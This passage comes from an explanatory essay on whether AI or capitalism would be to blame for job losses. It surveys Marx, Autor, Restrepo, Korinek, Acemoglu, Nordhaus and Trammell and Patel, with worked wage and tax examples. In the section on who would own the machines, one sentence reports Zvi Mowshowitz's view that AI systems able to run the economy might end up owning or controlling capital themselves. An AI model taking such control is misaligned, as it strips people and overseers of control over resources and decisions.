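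"That's not AI's fault" can be read more charitably, since people often blame whatever they think they can change. Hinton told Bartlett that nobody would stop AI because it was "too good for too many things", which left the rules for companies to work on. This would explain the remark, but it depends on a judgement about what is politically possible. By November 2026, Kennedy was describing Hinton as firmly in favour of slowing AI down.

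### Marx, Hawking and Chiang

The argument that owners, rather than machines, are to blame for the harm to workers is much older than AI. Karl Marx made it in 1867 in the first volume of *Capital* (chapter 15 in English editions). After describing how English workers had smashed machines, he wrote that they needed time and experience "to distinguish between machinery and its employment by capital". Like Hinton, he thought that machines could reduce toil and increase wealth, and that workers suffered because of how capitalists used the machines.

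But Marx noticed that defenders of the factories could use this distinction against their critics. They agreed that machinery itself was harmless, then wrongly treated objections to how it was used as opposition to progress. Marx compared them to Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, telling a jury that the knife was to blame for a cut throat and asking whether the jurors would ban knives.

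Marx's account of when capitalists use machines complicates Hinton's third claim. A capitalist buys a machine only if it costs less than the wages it saves, so very low pay can prevent automation. Marx reported that women in England still sometimes hauled canal boats because employing them cost less than using horses. He thought the scope for using machinery would be very different in a communist society. A society that cared more about sparing people unpleasant work might therefore automate more of it than a capitalist one, and would need some other way to give people an income.

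The physicist Stephen Hawking treated the question as one of distribution when he answered readers on Reddit in October 2015. He wrote that if machines produced everything people needed, everyone could live in luxurious leisure, but most people could end up miserably poor "if the machine-owners successfully lobby against wealth redistribution". Hawking gave a political reason why the gains might stay with owners. Hinton comes close to it only in passing, when he worries about companies owning politicians. Hawking's case is also simpler than Hinton's, because it assumes that machines already do all the necessary work.

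The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang told the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein in 2021 that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism". He suggested that people would worry much less about new technology if the whole world were run like Denmark, with universal healthcare and perhaps a basic income. Denmark has private companies that compete for profit, so his example is a different kind of capitalism, as is Hinton's regulated capitalism.

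Unlike Hinton, Chiang has explained what he means by capitalism. In *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, published in the New Yorker in 2023, he defined it as a relationship in which private individuals with money profit from other people's work, not as buying and selling at market prices, which many economic systems have. By that definition, the ten workers who own their office no longer work under capitalism, at least within the office, yet competition from the other office still halves their income. If Hinton means private ownership, giving workers the company would be a remedy, but a poor one in this case. If he means competition for profit, weak regulation, or low taxes on the rich, the remedies would be different. He did not specify which he meant in his remark to the Financial Times.

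## The case that mass unemployment will not come

Economists who doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment mostly dispute the fourth step of Hinton's argument, that there will be too few new jobs. They can accept that AI will do a lot of office work and that many people will lose their current jobs, but they think employers will find other work for them, as they did when earlier machines replaced workers.

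People have had similar fears before. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) describes a 1978 BBC programme about the microprocessor, whose listing warned of productivity gains that "will cost millions of jobs". Computers spread through offices and factories, but total employment in rich countries kept growing. That record is reassuring only if AI resembles earlier machines, so the reasons employment recovered matter more than the recovery itself.

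### Work is not a fixed quantity

The number of jobs in an economy is not fixed, so a machine can take a job without leaving one fewer for people. Economists call the common assumption that the number is fixed the lump-of-labour fallacy. Money saved on one kind of work can pay for another, as when the health service in the earlier example spends its 40 saved salaries on nurses. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, point out that as employment in farming, textiles and mining shrank, work expanded in fields such as medicine, software and entertainment.

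The new jobs may pay less than the old ones. Suppose AI replaces 20 clerks who earned $50,000 each, and customers save $1 million a year after the cost of the AI. They spend it all in restaurants, which pay half of it to their staff. That $500,000 would cover ten jobs at the clerks' old salary or 20 jobs at $25,000. The other half goes to food, rent and profit, and some of it will pay workers elsewhere.

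Hinton's forecast does not depend on the fallacy, because people may spend their savings on things AI makes. Any new jobs may also open years later or in another city, or require skills the clerks don't have.

### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

Some of the extra spending goes to work that did not exist before a technology arrived. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his colleagues measured how much Americans came to depend on such work between 1940 and 2018.

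The US Census Bureau keeps an index of more than 30,000 job titles, which its staff use to classify the jobs people describe in their own words on census forms. When staff keep meeting a title that fits nothing in the index, managers decide whether to add it. "Airplane designer" was added in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "sommelier" in 2010. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions, excluding additions that only reworded an existing title. They estimated that roughly 60% of workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work.

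The 60% is approximate, because the Census Bureau does not count the workers under each title. If 60 of an occupation's 100 titles were new, Autor and colleagues assumed that 60% of its workers had new titles. A new title does not always mean a new activity. Restaurants employed wine waiters long before 2010, and Autor and colleagues say that new work is often new expertise in an old activity, or a niche that has grown.

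They also examined which inventions lead to new work, by comparing the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces. For example, a method for strengthening fingernails gives nail technicians another service to sell. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers perform, as a mail-processing machine does for mail handlers. Augmentation led to new job titles and higher employment, while automation reduced employment and did not lead to new titles.

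This result partly supports Hinton. Automating old jobs does not by itself create new ones, so much depends on whether AI also creates products that need human expertise. Autor and colleagues found signs that automation had reduced employment more strongly since 1980 than before, while augmentation had not become better at raising it. They warn, however, that their measures are too crude to settle the matter. Before 1980, much new work was in middle-paid office and factory jobs. Since then, new work for people without a degree has been mostly in low-paid personal and health services.

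New kinds of work also arrived slowly. Their share of employment rose to 60% over 78 years, which is less than one percentage point a year. In the earlier example of mass unemployment, AI removed 11 of 95 jobs. At the historical pace, new kinds of work would take about 15 years to employ that many people, although existing occupations such as nursing could also grow.

Hinton has asked what new jobs AI would create, and a fair answer is that nobody in 1940 could have listed the jobs of 2018 either. But people got those jobs because machines could not do them. If AI can do routine thinking in general, it may learn a new office task as quickly as a person can, in which case the task will create no job. New tasks protect employment only if people can do enough of them better or more cheaply than AI.

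### When AI does part of a job

Most jobs are bundles of tasks, and automating some of them can make the rest more valuable. A lawyer might spend three hours drafting documents and one hour advising each client, for a fee of $400. She sees ten clients in a 40-hour week and earns $100 an hour. If AI then does the drafting for $20 a client and the fee drops to $200, she can see 40 clients a week and earn $180 an hour, because only the advice still takes her time.

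She can do so only if she gets enough clients. If halving the fee to $200 doubles the number of clients (a price elasticity of 1), the profession needs half as many lawyers. For all of them to keep their jobs at that fee, the number of clients would have to quadruple. The lawyers left without work might compete by cutting the fee to $120, which would bring everyone's earnings back to $100 an hour and keep about 83% of the lawyers employed.

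The effect on pay also depends on which tasks AI takes over. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Autor and Neil Thompson, which found that the remaining work demands more skill and pays better when AI takes over the simpler tasks, but demands less skill and pays worse when it takes over the expert ones. Either could happen to Hinton's niece. If AI leaves her the complaints that need careful judgement, her work becomes more skilled. If she only checks AI's drafts for mistakes, her employer may be able to hire someone cheaper.

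Jobs are made up of many tasks, which is a good reason to distrust forecasts that count every job exposed to AI as lost. But this protects workers less as AI improves, because it can take over the remaining tasks one by one. An employer can also give one person the leftover tasks from five jobs.

### Comparative advantage

People could still find work even if AI were better at everything, according to the principle of comparative advantage. A worker who is worse at every task can still be worth employing at the tasks where they are least behind. David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century economist, used this principle to explain why a country gains from trade with one that produces everything more efficiently.

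Suppose that in an hour of computing time, AI can either check 60 pieces of software or write 12 letters, while a person can check one piece of software or write two letters in an hour. AI is 60 times as fast at checking software and six times as fast at writing letters. If computing is scarce and each software check sells for $10, using AI to write a letter takes five minutes in which it could have done $50 worth of software checks. An employer would therefore pay a person up to $50 a letter, or $100 an hour, even though AI writes letters much faster.

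The most that the letter-writer can earn depends on the price of computing:

maximum hourly wage = price of an hour of computing × (letters a person writes per hour ÷ letters AI writes per hour)

| Price of an hour of computing | Cost of a letter written by AI | Maximum hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | $50 | $100 |
| $60 | $5 | $10 |
| $6 | $0.50 | $1 |

If companies build so many data centres that computing costs $6 an hour, the person still has a comparative advantage in letters and can find work, but only at $1 an hour. The wage that comparative advantage guarantees may be too low to live on. Where the minimum wage is above $1, no employer could legally offer the job. Cheap AI would lower the price of many goods, but rent and food might not become much cheaper because they depend on land.

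Better AI also reduces the maximum wage. If AI learns to write 24 letters in an hour and the price of computing stays the same, the worker can earn only half as much. The argument is therefore most reassuring while computing is expensive and has many better uses than the work people do.

### Restrepo's model of abundant computing

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what happens as computing becomes abundant. In the model in Restrepo (2025), *We Won’t be Missed*, AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. (Restrepo sits on an advisory council of Anthropic.)

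Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy or food is bottleneck work, while supplementary work might include hospitality or the arts. AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, because the output of any bottleneck task left to people alone would stay the same and hold the whole economy back. AI may leave some of the supplementary work to people.

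In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes:

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the supply of computing power, *H* is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing power. Each worker earns *A* times the computing power needed to replace them, so workers' share of income is *H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*). If *H* is 60 and *Q* is 40, workers receive 60% of income. If *Q* grows to 5,940, they receive 1%, although their total pay has not changed.

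Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, and they would move there if they could earn more than in the AI economy. This result depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce resources. If land or energy is also scarce, the workers in the zone must outbid AI companies for it, and total wages could end up lower than before AI. Some workers may earn less even if total wages rise.

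Fortune (2026) summarised the model as an argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo writes more cautiously that much of today's work "may never be automated". But such work would not bring rising wages, because employers leave it to people when people will do it for less than the computing power would cost.

We can learn little about unemployment from the model, because it assumes competitive markets in which everyone who wants to work at the going wage can do so. It is relevant to Hinton mainly because it implies that his prediction about owners could come true even if nobody lost a job. Restrepo does describe how the transition might hurt workers. If shortages of computing power hold AI back, people move gradually from one task to the next. But if computing power is plentiful and AI suddenly learns a task, employment in that task falls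 at once, and workers take a pay cut when AI masters the last task that only they could do.

### Korinek's models

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model an economy in which AI takes over increasingly complex tasks. If there are always enough harder tasks left for people, wages can rise forever. If human work has a maximum complexity and AI reaches it, wages collapse. They may fall before then if automation displaces workers faster than investment creates work for them.

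Korinek's September 2026 paper with Jones and colleagues covers the United States up to 2030 and includes unemployment. It divides workers into those in cognitive occupations, such as professional, sales and office jobs, and everyone else. AI displaces cognitive workers, who must then look for jobs, mostly in the other group. Anthropic's research institute published the paper, and two of the three scenarios are far from reassuring about office work:

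| Result in 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Effect on workers | Unemployment 0.1 points higher | Cognitive employment about 4% lower | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations than they would have been without AI, and 34% higher in other occupations. If cognitive workers made up half the labour force and 4% of the others were unemployed, the overall unemployment rate would be between 11% and 12%. That would pass the threshold for mass unemployment if it lasted, but the model does not extend past 2030.

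The result depends on how fast AI takes over tasks, how hard it is for an office worker to become, say, an electrician, and how slowly employers cut wages. If wages fall quickly, more people keep their jobs at lower pay. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also leave out advances in robotics, which could take the jobs that displaced office workers move into, and the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less, causing further job losses. Both omissions make the extreme scenario milder than it might be. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so we can't tell from steady employment figures in 2026 which one is under way.

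### Huang and LeCun

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has also attacked Hinton's record as a forecaster, told Bloomberg in June 2026: "People talk about AI reducing jobs. Complete nonsense" (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Job Losses Are Complete Nonsense*). Huang said that the number of software engineers was increasing, and asked why a company wouldn't want to hire more of them if AI allowed one engineer to produce $9 trillion worth of work.

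Phillips notes that the $9 trillion is rhetoric, but the argument makes sense if demand for software grows faster than engineers' productivity. There is some evidence for this. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* reported in July that US job postings in software development had risen 15% since February 2025, though mostly for senior roles. The argument does not apply to work for which demand hardly grows, such as answering complaints.

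Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, so it has a stake in this debate. Its revenue in the quarter before Huang's remarks was $81.6 billion, 85% more than a year earlier. It would also sell chips to companies that replaced their workers, so its sales do not depend on Huang being right. But public fear of unemployment could lead to rules that slow AI down, which gives him a reason to play down the danger.

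Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and was formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on X in April 2026 that Hinton understood the effects of technological revolutions on jobs "even less than Dario", meaning Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (LeCun, 2026). He advised people to ignore AI scientists and company heads on labour economics and to listen to economists such as Philippe Aghion, Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee and Autor. In May, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026) reported a similar complaint about company heads.

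It is good advice, and it also applies to LeCun, who has his own view of AI's economic effects. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) quotes him as saying that this technological revolution is not "qualitatively different" from earlier ones.

At least three of the economists he recommended are less sure. Brynjolfsson helped organise a statement in July 2026 calling for preparation for much more powerful AI, and Acemoglu signed it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The co-directors of MIT's Stone Center, including Autor, also signed, according to the centre's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The statement warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. It lists "large-scale job displacement" among the risks but does not predict mass unemployment. It had nearly 2,000 signatories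 by 15 July, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

### What economists expect

Surveys show that economists are less certain than either Hinton or Huang. In May 2026, the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked a panel of US economists whether they agreed that AI would substantially increase unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. Chicago Booth Review reported that, with answers weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds of the panel were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed. The panel was more worried about pay, with more than half agreeing that AI would reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers.

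A Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists in June found a similar spread of views. Eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to Platformer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the most detailed forecasts, which came from 69 economists surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 14% chance that by 2030 AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all household and industrial tasks. Even in that case, they forecast an unemployment rate of only 6%.

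The full paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), found that disagreement was mainly about whether new AI capabilities would affect the economy, rather than whether they would arrive. Many of the economists expected companies to adopt AI slowly, as they had with electricity and computers. The sample was small, and the economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though the researchers adjusted for experience and region.

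AI has also improved quickly since the survey closed. The economists gave a 47% chance to the middle scenario for 2030, in which AI can complete coding tasks that take a person five days, or about 40 working hours. If METR's latest trend continues, the best AI will be able to complete tasks of more than 40 hours in early 2027, though only about half the time. Software is just one part of that scenario, but the economists may have given too little weight to rapid progress.

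The forecast of 6% unemployment also leaves out people who stop looking for work. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to about 59% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They expected an ageing population to cause some of this decline, but the Forecasting Research Institute attributes roughly half of the fall by 2050 to AI, or about 10 million jobs.

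## Other accounts of who or what is to blame

Many people who expect AI to hurt workers blame something other than capitalism as a whole. Some economists blame particular choices by governments and companies, such as taxing wages more heavily than machines. Others think sufficiently capable machines would move income to their owners in any market economy. Some economists also doubt that innovators will keep much of the gain, and some socialists agree with Hinton about the cause but think regulation is too weak a remedy.

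### Choices about technology

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, MIT economists who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics with James Robinson, argue that people choose how technology affects work. In their book *Power and Progress* (2023), they reject the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that wages rise automatically when machines make an economy more productive. They point out that British workers gained little from the early factories for decades, and that conditions improved after new industries created work for people and workers won more political power. On this view, a company could develop AI to replace nurses or to help them treat more difficult cases, and the result depends largely on who controls research and investment.

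Taxes affect that choice too. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) argues that American taxes encourage companies to automate more than is good for society. Brown, writing for MIT's business school, reports the paper's finding that labour was taxed at an average of 25% over recent decades, while the rate on equipment, software and buildings fell to 5% in the 2000s and 2010s. The rate on those assets had been 15% in the 1990s, according to the Tax Foundation, a think tank that criticises the paper. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* puts the labour rate at more than 28.5%. It also describes bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct much of a machine's cost immediately instead of over its useful life.

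Suppose a company can hire a clerk who wants $40,000 a year after tax, or lease a machine whose owner wants $45,000 after tax for the same work. Without taxes, the clerk would be $5,000 cheaper. If tax takes 25% of what the company pays for labour and 5% of what it pays for the machine, the costs are:

clerk = $40,000 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = $53,333

machine = $45,000 ÷ (1 − 0.05) = $47,368

The company now saves about $6,000 by choosing the machine, even though the machine is a more expensive way to do the work. The government also collects about $11,000 less. In reality, taxes on capital fall mainly on the investor's return, not the whole lease, which makes the machine cheaper still.

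But the tax difference changes the company's decision only if the machine's owner wants between $40,000 and about $50,700. If AI could do the clerk's job for $5,000, the company would choose it even if both tax rates were the same. Taxes therefore explain barely profitable automation better than they explain automation by the very cheap AI that Hinton expects.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo are mainly concerned with barely profitable automation, which they argue displaces workers without raising productivity much. The Tax Foundation illustrates this argument with self-checkout machines in grocery stores, and objects that workers freed from the checkout can do other useful things. That is true if the store or another employer has work for them.

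Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the best tax rates on labour and capital would raise US employment by 4.02% and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. They estimate that more modest reforms would raise employment by 1.14% to 1.96%, and in that case they also recommend a tax on automation. These gains are useful but small compared with mass unemployment. In the earlier example, AI removed 11 of 95 jobs, and a 4% increase in employment would restore about four.

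Economists usually defend low taxes on capital by arguing that high ones discourage investment much more than taxes on wages discourage work. According to BloombergQuint, the authors reply that historical evidence shows capital and labour responding to taxes about equally. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, disputes the comparison of tax rates and argues that higher taxes on machinery would slow wage growth (ITIF, 2020).

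Since then, Congress has moved further from what Acemoglu and his colleagues recommend. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 again lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. If a government cut taxes on labour and raised them on machines, and companies still automated just as much, the tax part of the explanation would look wrong. The broader claim that institutions influence technology would need other tests, such as comparing how workers fared in Germany and the United States when companies there adopted industrial robots.

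### Nordhaus on who gets the gains

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and another Nobel laureate, estimated that American innovators keep only about 2.2% of the value they create. ITIF cites this estimate to support its view that consumers gain most from innovation. If the same held for AI, most of the gains would reach customers as lower prices, even though companies developed it for profit.

Nordhaus published the estimate in 2004 in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. The title refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described how innovators earn high profits until rivals copy them. Nordhaus compared profits with productivity in US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, rather than adding up the earnings from individual inventions. If innovators had kept most of the savings from better methods, profits should have risen strongly with productivity. He estimated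 that they initially kept about 7% of the gain, and that this advantage then shrank by about 20% a year.

If an invention saves $100 a year, the innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about $4.50 in the third. After 16 years, the innovator has kept about $34 of the $1,600 saved, or roughly 2%. (Nordhaus's calculation also gives less weight to later years.) In the earlier model of profits and jobs, this would mean a pass-through of more than 90% at first and nearly 100% later.

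The estimate is an average for a whole economy over half a century, and AI companies may do much better. Korinek and Stiglitz explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017) that innovators earn more than their costs when few others can enter the market. Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, can keep a company dominant even after its patents expire. An AI company could benefit from both, but only if customers can't easily switch to a rival's model.

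The 2.2% also leaves out most of what owners earn, because it covers the extra profits from innovation but not the ordinary return on data centres, factories or shares. Even 2.2% of a very large gain can make a few people extremely rich. If AI created $10 trillion of value, 2.2% would be $220 billion.

The customers who gain from lower prices are not necessarily the workers who lose their jobs. A clerk who loses a $40,000 salary may save a few hundred dollars a year on cheaper services. Korinek and Stiglitz note that lower prices mainly help people who have money to spend, and that low-skilled workers might gain more from programmes funded by taxes on innovators' profits.

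People who find Nordhaus's estimate reassuring usually want governments to leave innovators' profits alone. ITIF argues that high profits must also pay for failed projects, noting that only 13.8% of drugs entering clinical trials win US approval. Korinek and Stiglitz would use competition law to lower prices, and consider shortening patents to pass gains to workers sooner. The optimistic view would be wrong about AI if the leading companies kept earning exceptional profits for a decade or more while their costs fell much faster than their prices.

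### When machines can replace every worker

The idea that technology itself can move income from workers to owners is about two centuries old. Krugman describes how David Ricardo, after first thinking otherwise, concluded that machinery could reduce wages even while it increased a country's output. Korinek and Stiglitz show how this could happen with machines that can do everything a worker does. In their model:

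output = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*)

Here *K* is traditional capital, such as buildings and tools, *H* is the number of human workers and *M* is the number of machine workers. The model adds people and machines together because one can replace the other exactly. The function *F* gives the output from any combination of inputs, and doubling all the inputs doubles the output.

When owners add machine workers, labour becomes more plentiful relative to traditional capital, such as buildings and tools. Wages therefore fall and the return on traditional capital rises. Apart from what an extra machine earns for its own work, the owners of traditional capital gain exactly what the existing workers, human and machine, lose.

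In a simple version of *F*, output is the square root of *K* × (*H* + *M*), and half of all income goes to labour. The table starts with 100 units of capital and 100 people, then adds 300 machine workers.

| Stage | Capital | Machine workers | Output | Total human pay | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Machines arrive | 100 | 300 | 200 | 25 | 12.5% |
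| Capital catches up | 400 | 300 | 400 | 50 | 12.5% |

Output doubles when the machines arrive, but people's pay halves. Pay recovers once owners have built enough additional buildings and tools that labour is no longer unusually plentiful. By then output is four times its original level, but people still receive only an eighth of it. If capital and machine workers continued to multiply, the human share would approach zero.

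If production also needs land, wages eventually fall, as they can in Restrepo's model, and landowners receive the gains. The government could tax landowners to compensate workers without discouraging production, since the tax would not change the amount of land.

Everyone in the table still has a job, so the model predicts inequality rather than mass unemployment. Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons why unemployment might follow. Employers may keep wages above the market level because workers put in less effort when they think their pay is unfair. People may also lose jobs faster than they can find new ones.

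Korinek and Stiglitz also complicate the case for blaming markets. In an ideal market, people could buy insurance against new technology before knowing whether they would be workers or inventors. Inventors who became rich would have to compensate workers who lost. Nobody sells such insurance, partly because nobody can write a contract about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore regard redistribution as a substitute for the missing insurance market, whereas many of its opponents see it as interference with markets.

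### Who would own the machines

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider what full automation would do to inherited wealth. They begin with the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to become more concentrated because rich people save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A person can use only so many hammers, so as owners accumulated them, the return on each one fell and the people who could use them earned more. This would stop if robots could use the hammers.

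Income would then depend on what people owned. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 1% of Americans held 54% of households' shares in public companies in 2023, and the poorer half held 1%. Dividends paid to households would be divided in the same proportions.

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steeply progressive tax on capital, which takes a larger percentage from richer owners, could prevent extreme inequality. Countries would have to coordinate the tax, because investors could otherwise put new investment wherever taxes were lower. If investors earned a 5% return and reinvested all of it in the lower-tax of two countries, that country would have twice as much capital as the other in around a decade. With a 100% return, this would take a year.

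The economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the prediction and the remedy. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he accepts that the owners' share could rise a great deal, but argues that it would approach 100% only under extreme conditions. Unless machines can replace workers perfectly, capital would have to keep growing without limit for that to happen. Fast progress makes such growth harder, because new AI hardware quickly makes old hardware obsolete. If hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, it must earn at least 33% a year, however much of it already exists.

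Albrecht adds that a tax on capital would lead people to save less, so companies would have fewer machines for their employees to use and wages would fall. This is a strong objection while most people still live on wages, but it matters less as wages become a smaller part of income. In *Dos Capital*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the government could also give the revenue to workers. His own reason for doubting the scenario is that AI systems able to run the whole economy might end up owning or controlling the capital themselves.

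Some replies question whether people would want machines to do everything. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson argues that people will continue to value art, companionship and entertainment because they come from other people. Trammell took up this possibility in March 2026. His essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), gives an example in which a person's satisfaction depends on machine-made goods (*m*) and human-made goods (*h*):

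satisfaction = 10 × (1 − exp(−*m*)) + (1 − exp(−*h*))

The term exp(−*m*) shrinks towards zero as *m* grows, so each additional machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one. But suppose *h* stays at 1 because the number of people is limited. If *m* is also 1, human work receives about 9% of spending. The share rises to 52% at *m* = 5 and 99% at *m* = 10, because people have so many machine-made goods that another is worth almost nothing to them.

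Trammell doubts this will happen. Other things will remain scarce too, including natural resources, and people may never tire of buying some of what machines provide, such as extra years of life. Human performances also take up time that people could spend on better machine-made entertainment. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for only 1.1% of American GDP today, and wages in the sector for less than 0.6%.

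The ownership argument would fail if AI and robots could do almost any work cheaply and workers' share of income still held steady. The argument cannot explain job losses in 2026, because people are still necessary for much of production. Trammell and Patel themselves cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital was not a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

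### Socialist accounts

Some socialists also blame capitalism. In *AI and jobs*, a discussion on the website of the World Socialist Movement, a participant called Roberto writes that "AI is not the problem — capitalism is". According to another post, owners will use every new technology to accumulate capital as long as companies produce for profit. The proposed remedy is to move beyond wage labour, so that people no longer have to sell their work to live. These are the opinions of individual participants, not a party programme.

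Liu's *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* draws on Marx and Ricardo to argue that job losses and insecure work follow from the internal logic of capitalism. Marx argues in *Capital* that competition forces companies to buy labour-saving machines. The people they dismiss join a "reserve army" of unemployed workers, whose need for jobs holds down everyone else's pay. Unemployment therefore benefits employers as a group, even if none of them intends it.

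This gives socialists a reason to think that Hinton's remedy, stronger regulation, would not last. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki made a related argument in 1943. He thought governments could create full employment by spending more, but that business leaders would oppose keeping it because workers who do not fear being fired are harder to control. Hinton's worry about companies owning politicians also suggests that regulation might not last.

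The decades after the Second World War are some evidence against the stronger socialist claim. Companies in Western Europe and the United States automated a lot of work, yet unemployment was mostly low and wages rose quickly. Socialists can reply that unions were unusually strong and growth unusually fast. But if that is why workers did well, how they fare under capitalism depends a good deal on particular institutions, as Acemoglu and Johnson argue.

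Socialists would also need to show that another system could do better. The Soviet Union reported almost no unemployment, partly because state enterprises kept more workers than they needed, but its people were much poorer than those of Western Europe. Some socialists doubt that automation is the main problem. Aaron Benanav, in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), blames the shortage of good jobs mostly on slow economic growth.

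### Where these accounts contradict Hinton

Nordhaus's estimate is the most direct challenge to Hinton's prediction that AI will make a few people much richer and most people poorer. If companies pass on nearly all the savings from AI to customers, most people could become better off. The estimate does not refute his prediction about jobs, because even if companies pass on all the savings, workers will lose jobs wherever customers have little use for more of the product.

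The argument about full replacement contradicts Hinton's statement that AI is not at fault. According to this argument, wages kept up under capitalism because companies needed workers, and machines that can do all the work would remove that need. Ownership still matters, because a country could share the income by taxing the machines' owners heavily or by owning the machines itself. Trammell and Patel therefore attribute the danger to the combination of such machines and concentrated private ownership, which is a much narrower cause than "the capitalist system".

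Acemoglu and Johnson contradict less of Hinton's view. Like him, they think that companies can profit at workers' expense and that better rules could prevent it. Their account is more exact because they identify rules that a capitalist country could change, such as the tax rates on wages and machines. Hinton had no such proposal when Bartlett asked him about jobs. The socialists agree with Hinton that capitalism is the cause, but contradict his view that regulation can make it work for everyone.

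Trammell and Patel call it "hopeless" to try to steer technology permanently so that production always needs workers, because replacing them becomes more profitable as wages rise. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model in *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), steering innovation towards helping workers becomes more valuable as technology starts to reduce the value of labour. Past a certain point the benefits of steering decline, and governments do better to rely more on redistribution. Hinton's forecast about paralegals and call-centre workers fits the earlier stage, when a government can still influence which jobs companies automate. If the superintelligence he also expects can do nearly all work, who owns it will matter far more.

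## Whether AI is shrinking entry-level jobs

Ma, not Hinton, wrote the sentence in Fortune about AI shrinking opportunities "especially at the entry level", but economists have tested that claim more closely than anything Hinton said. They have found that young Americans' job prospects are worsening in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those in which current AI could do or speed up a large share of the tasks. Employers are hiring fewer beginners for these jobs rather than dismissing more workers. It is much harder to tell how much of the decline AI has caused, because hiring slowed for several other reasons at about the same time.

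### Why beginners might lose out first

In many office jobs, beginners start with tasks that are easy to specify and check, such as fixing bugs in code or reviewing legal documents. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, describe such tasks as intellectually mundane, a phrase close to Hinton's "mundane intellectual labour". New graduates also rely mainly on written knowledge, and AI learned from the same kind of text. Experienced workers have learned more on the job, such as how to tell when a client is about to leave.

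AI could instead make beginners more attractive to employers. In several experiments, it raised the output of inexperienced workers more than that of experienced ones. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, AI reduces the number of juniors an employer needs by taking over some of their tasks and speeding up others, but it also lets juniors do work that used to go to seniors. At companies that had adopted AI, tasks exposed to AI became less common in advertisements for junior jobs, but there was little sign of juniors being given senior tasks.

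Leaving a post empty is also cheaper than dismissing someone. Suppose a new analyst costs $80,000 a year and produces work worth $60,000 in her first year and $100,000 in each later year. Her employer loses $20,000 in the first year, recovers it in the second and makes money from the third. If the employer expects AI to take over the work in two years, it gains nothing by hiring her. But an analyst who has already finished her first year brings in $20,000 a year more than she costs, so the employer keeps her for now.

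Hiring can therefore fall before AI does any of the work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest this is one reason junior hiring fell so soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If employers have overestimated what AI will soon be able to do, the fall could be temporary.

### The Stanford payroll study

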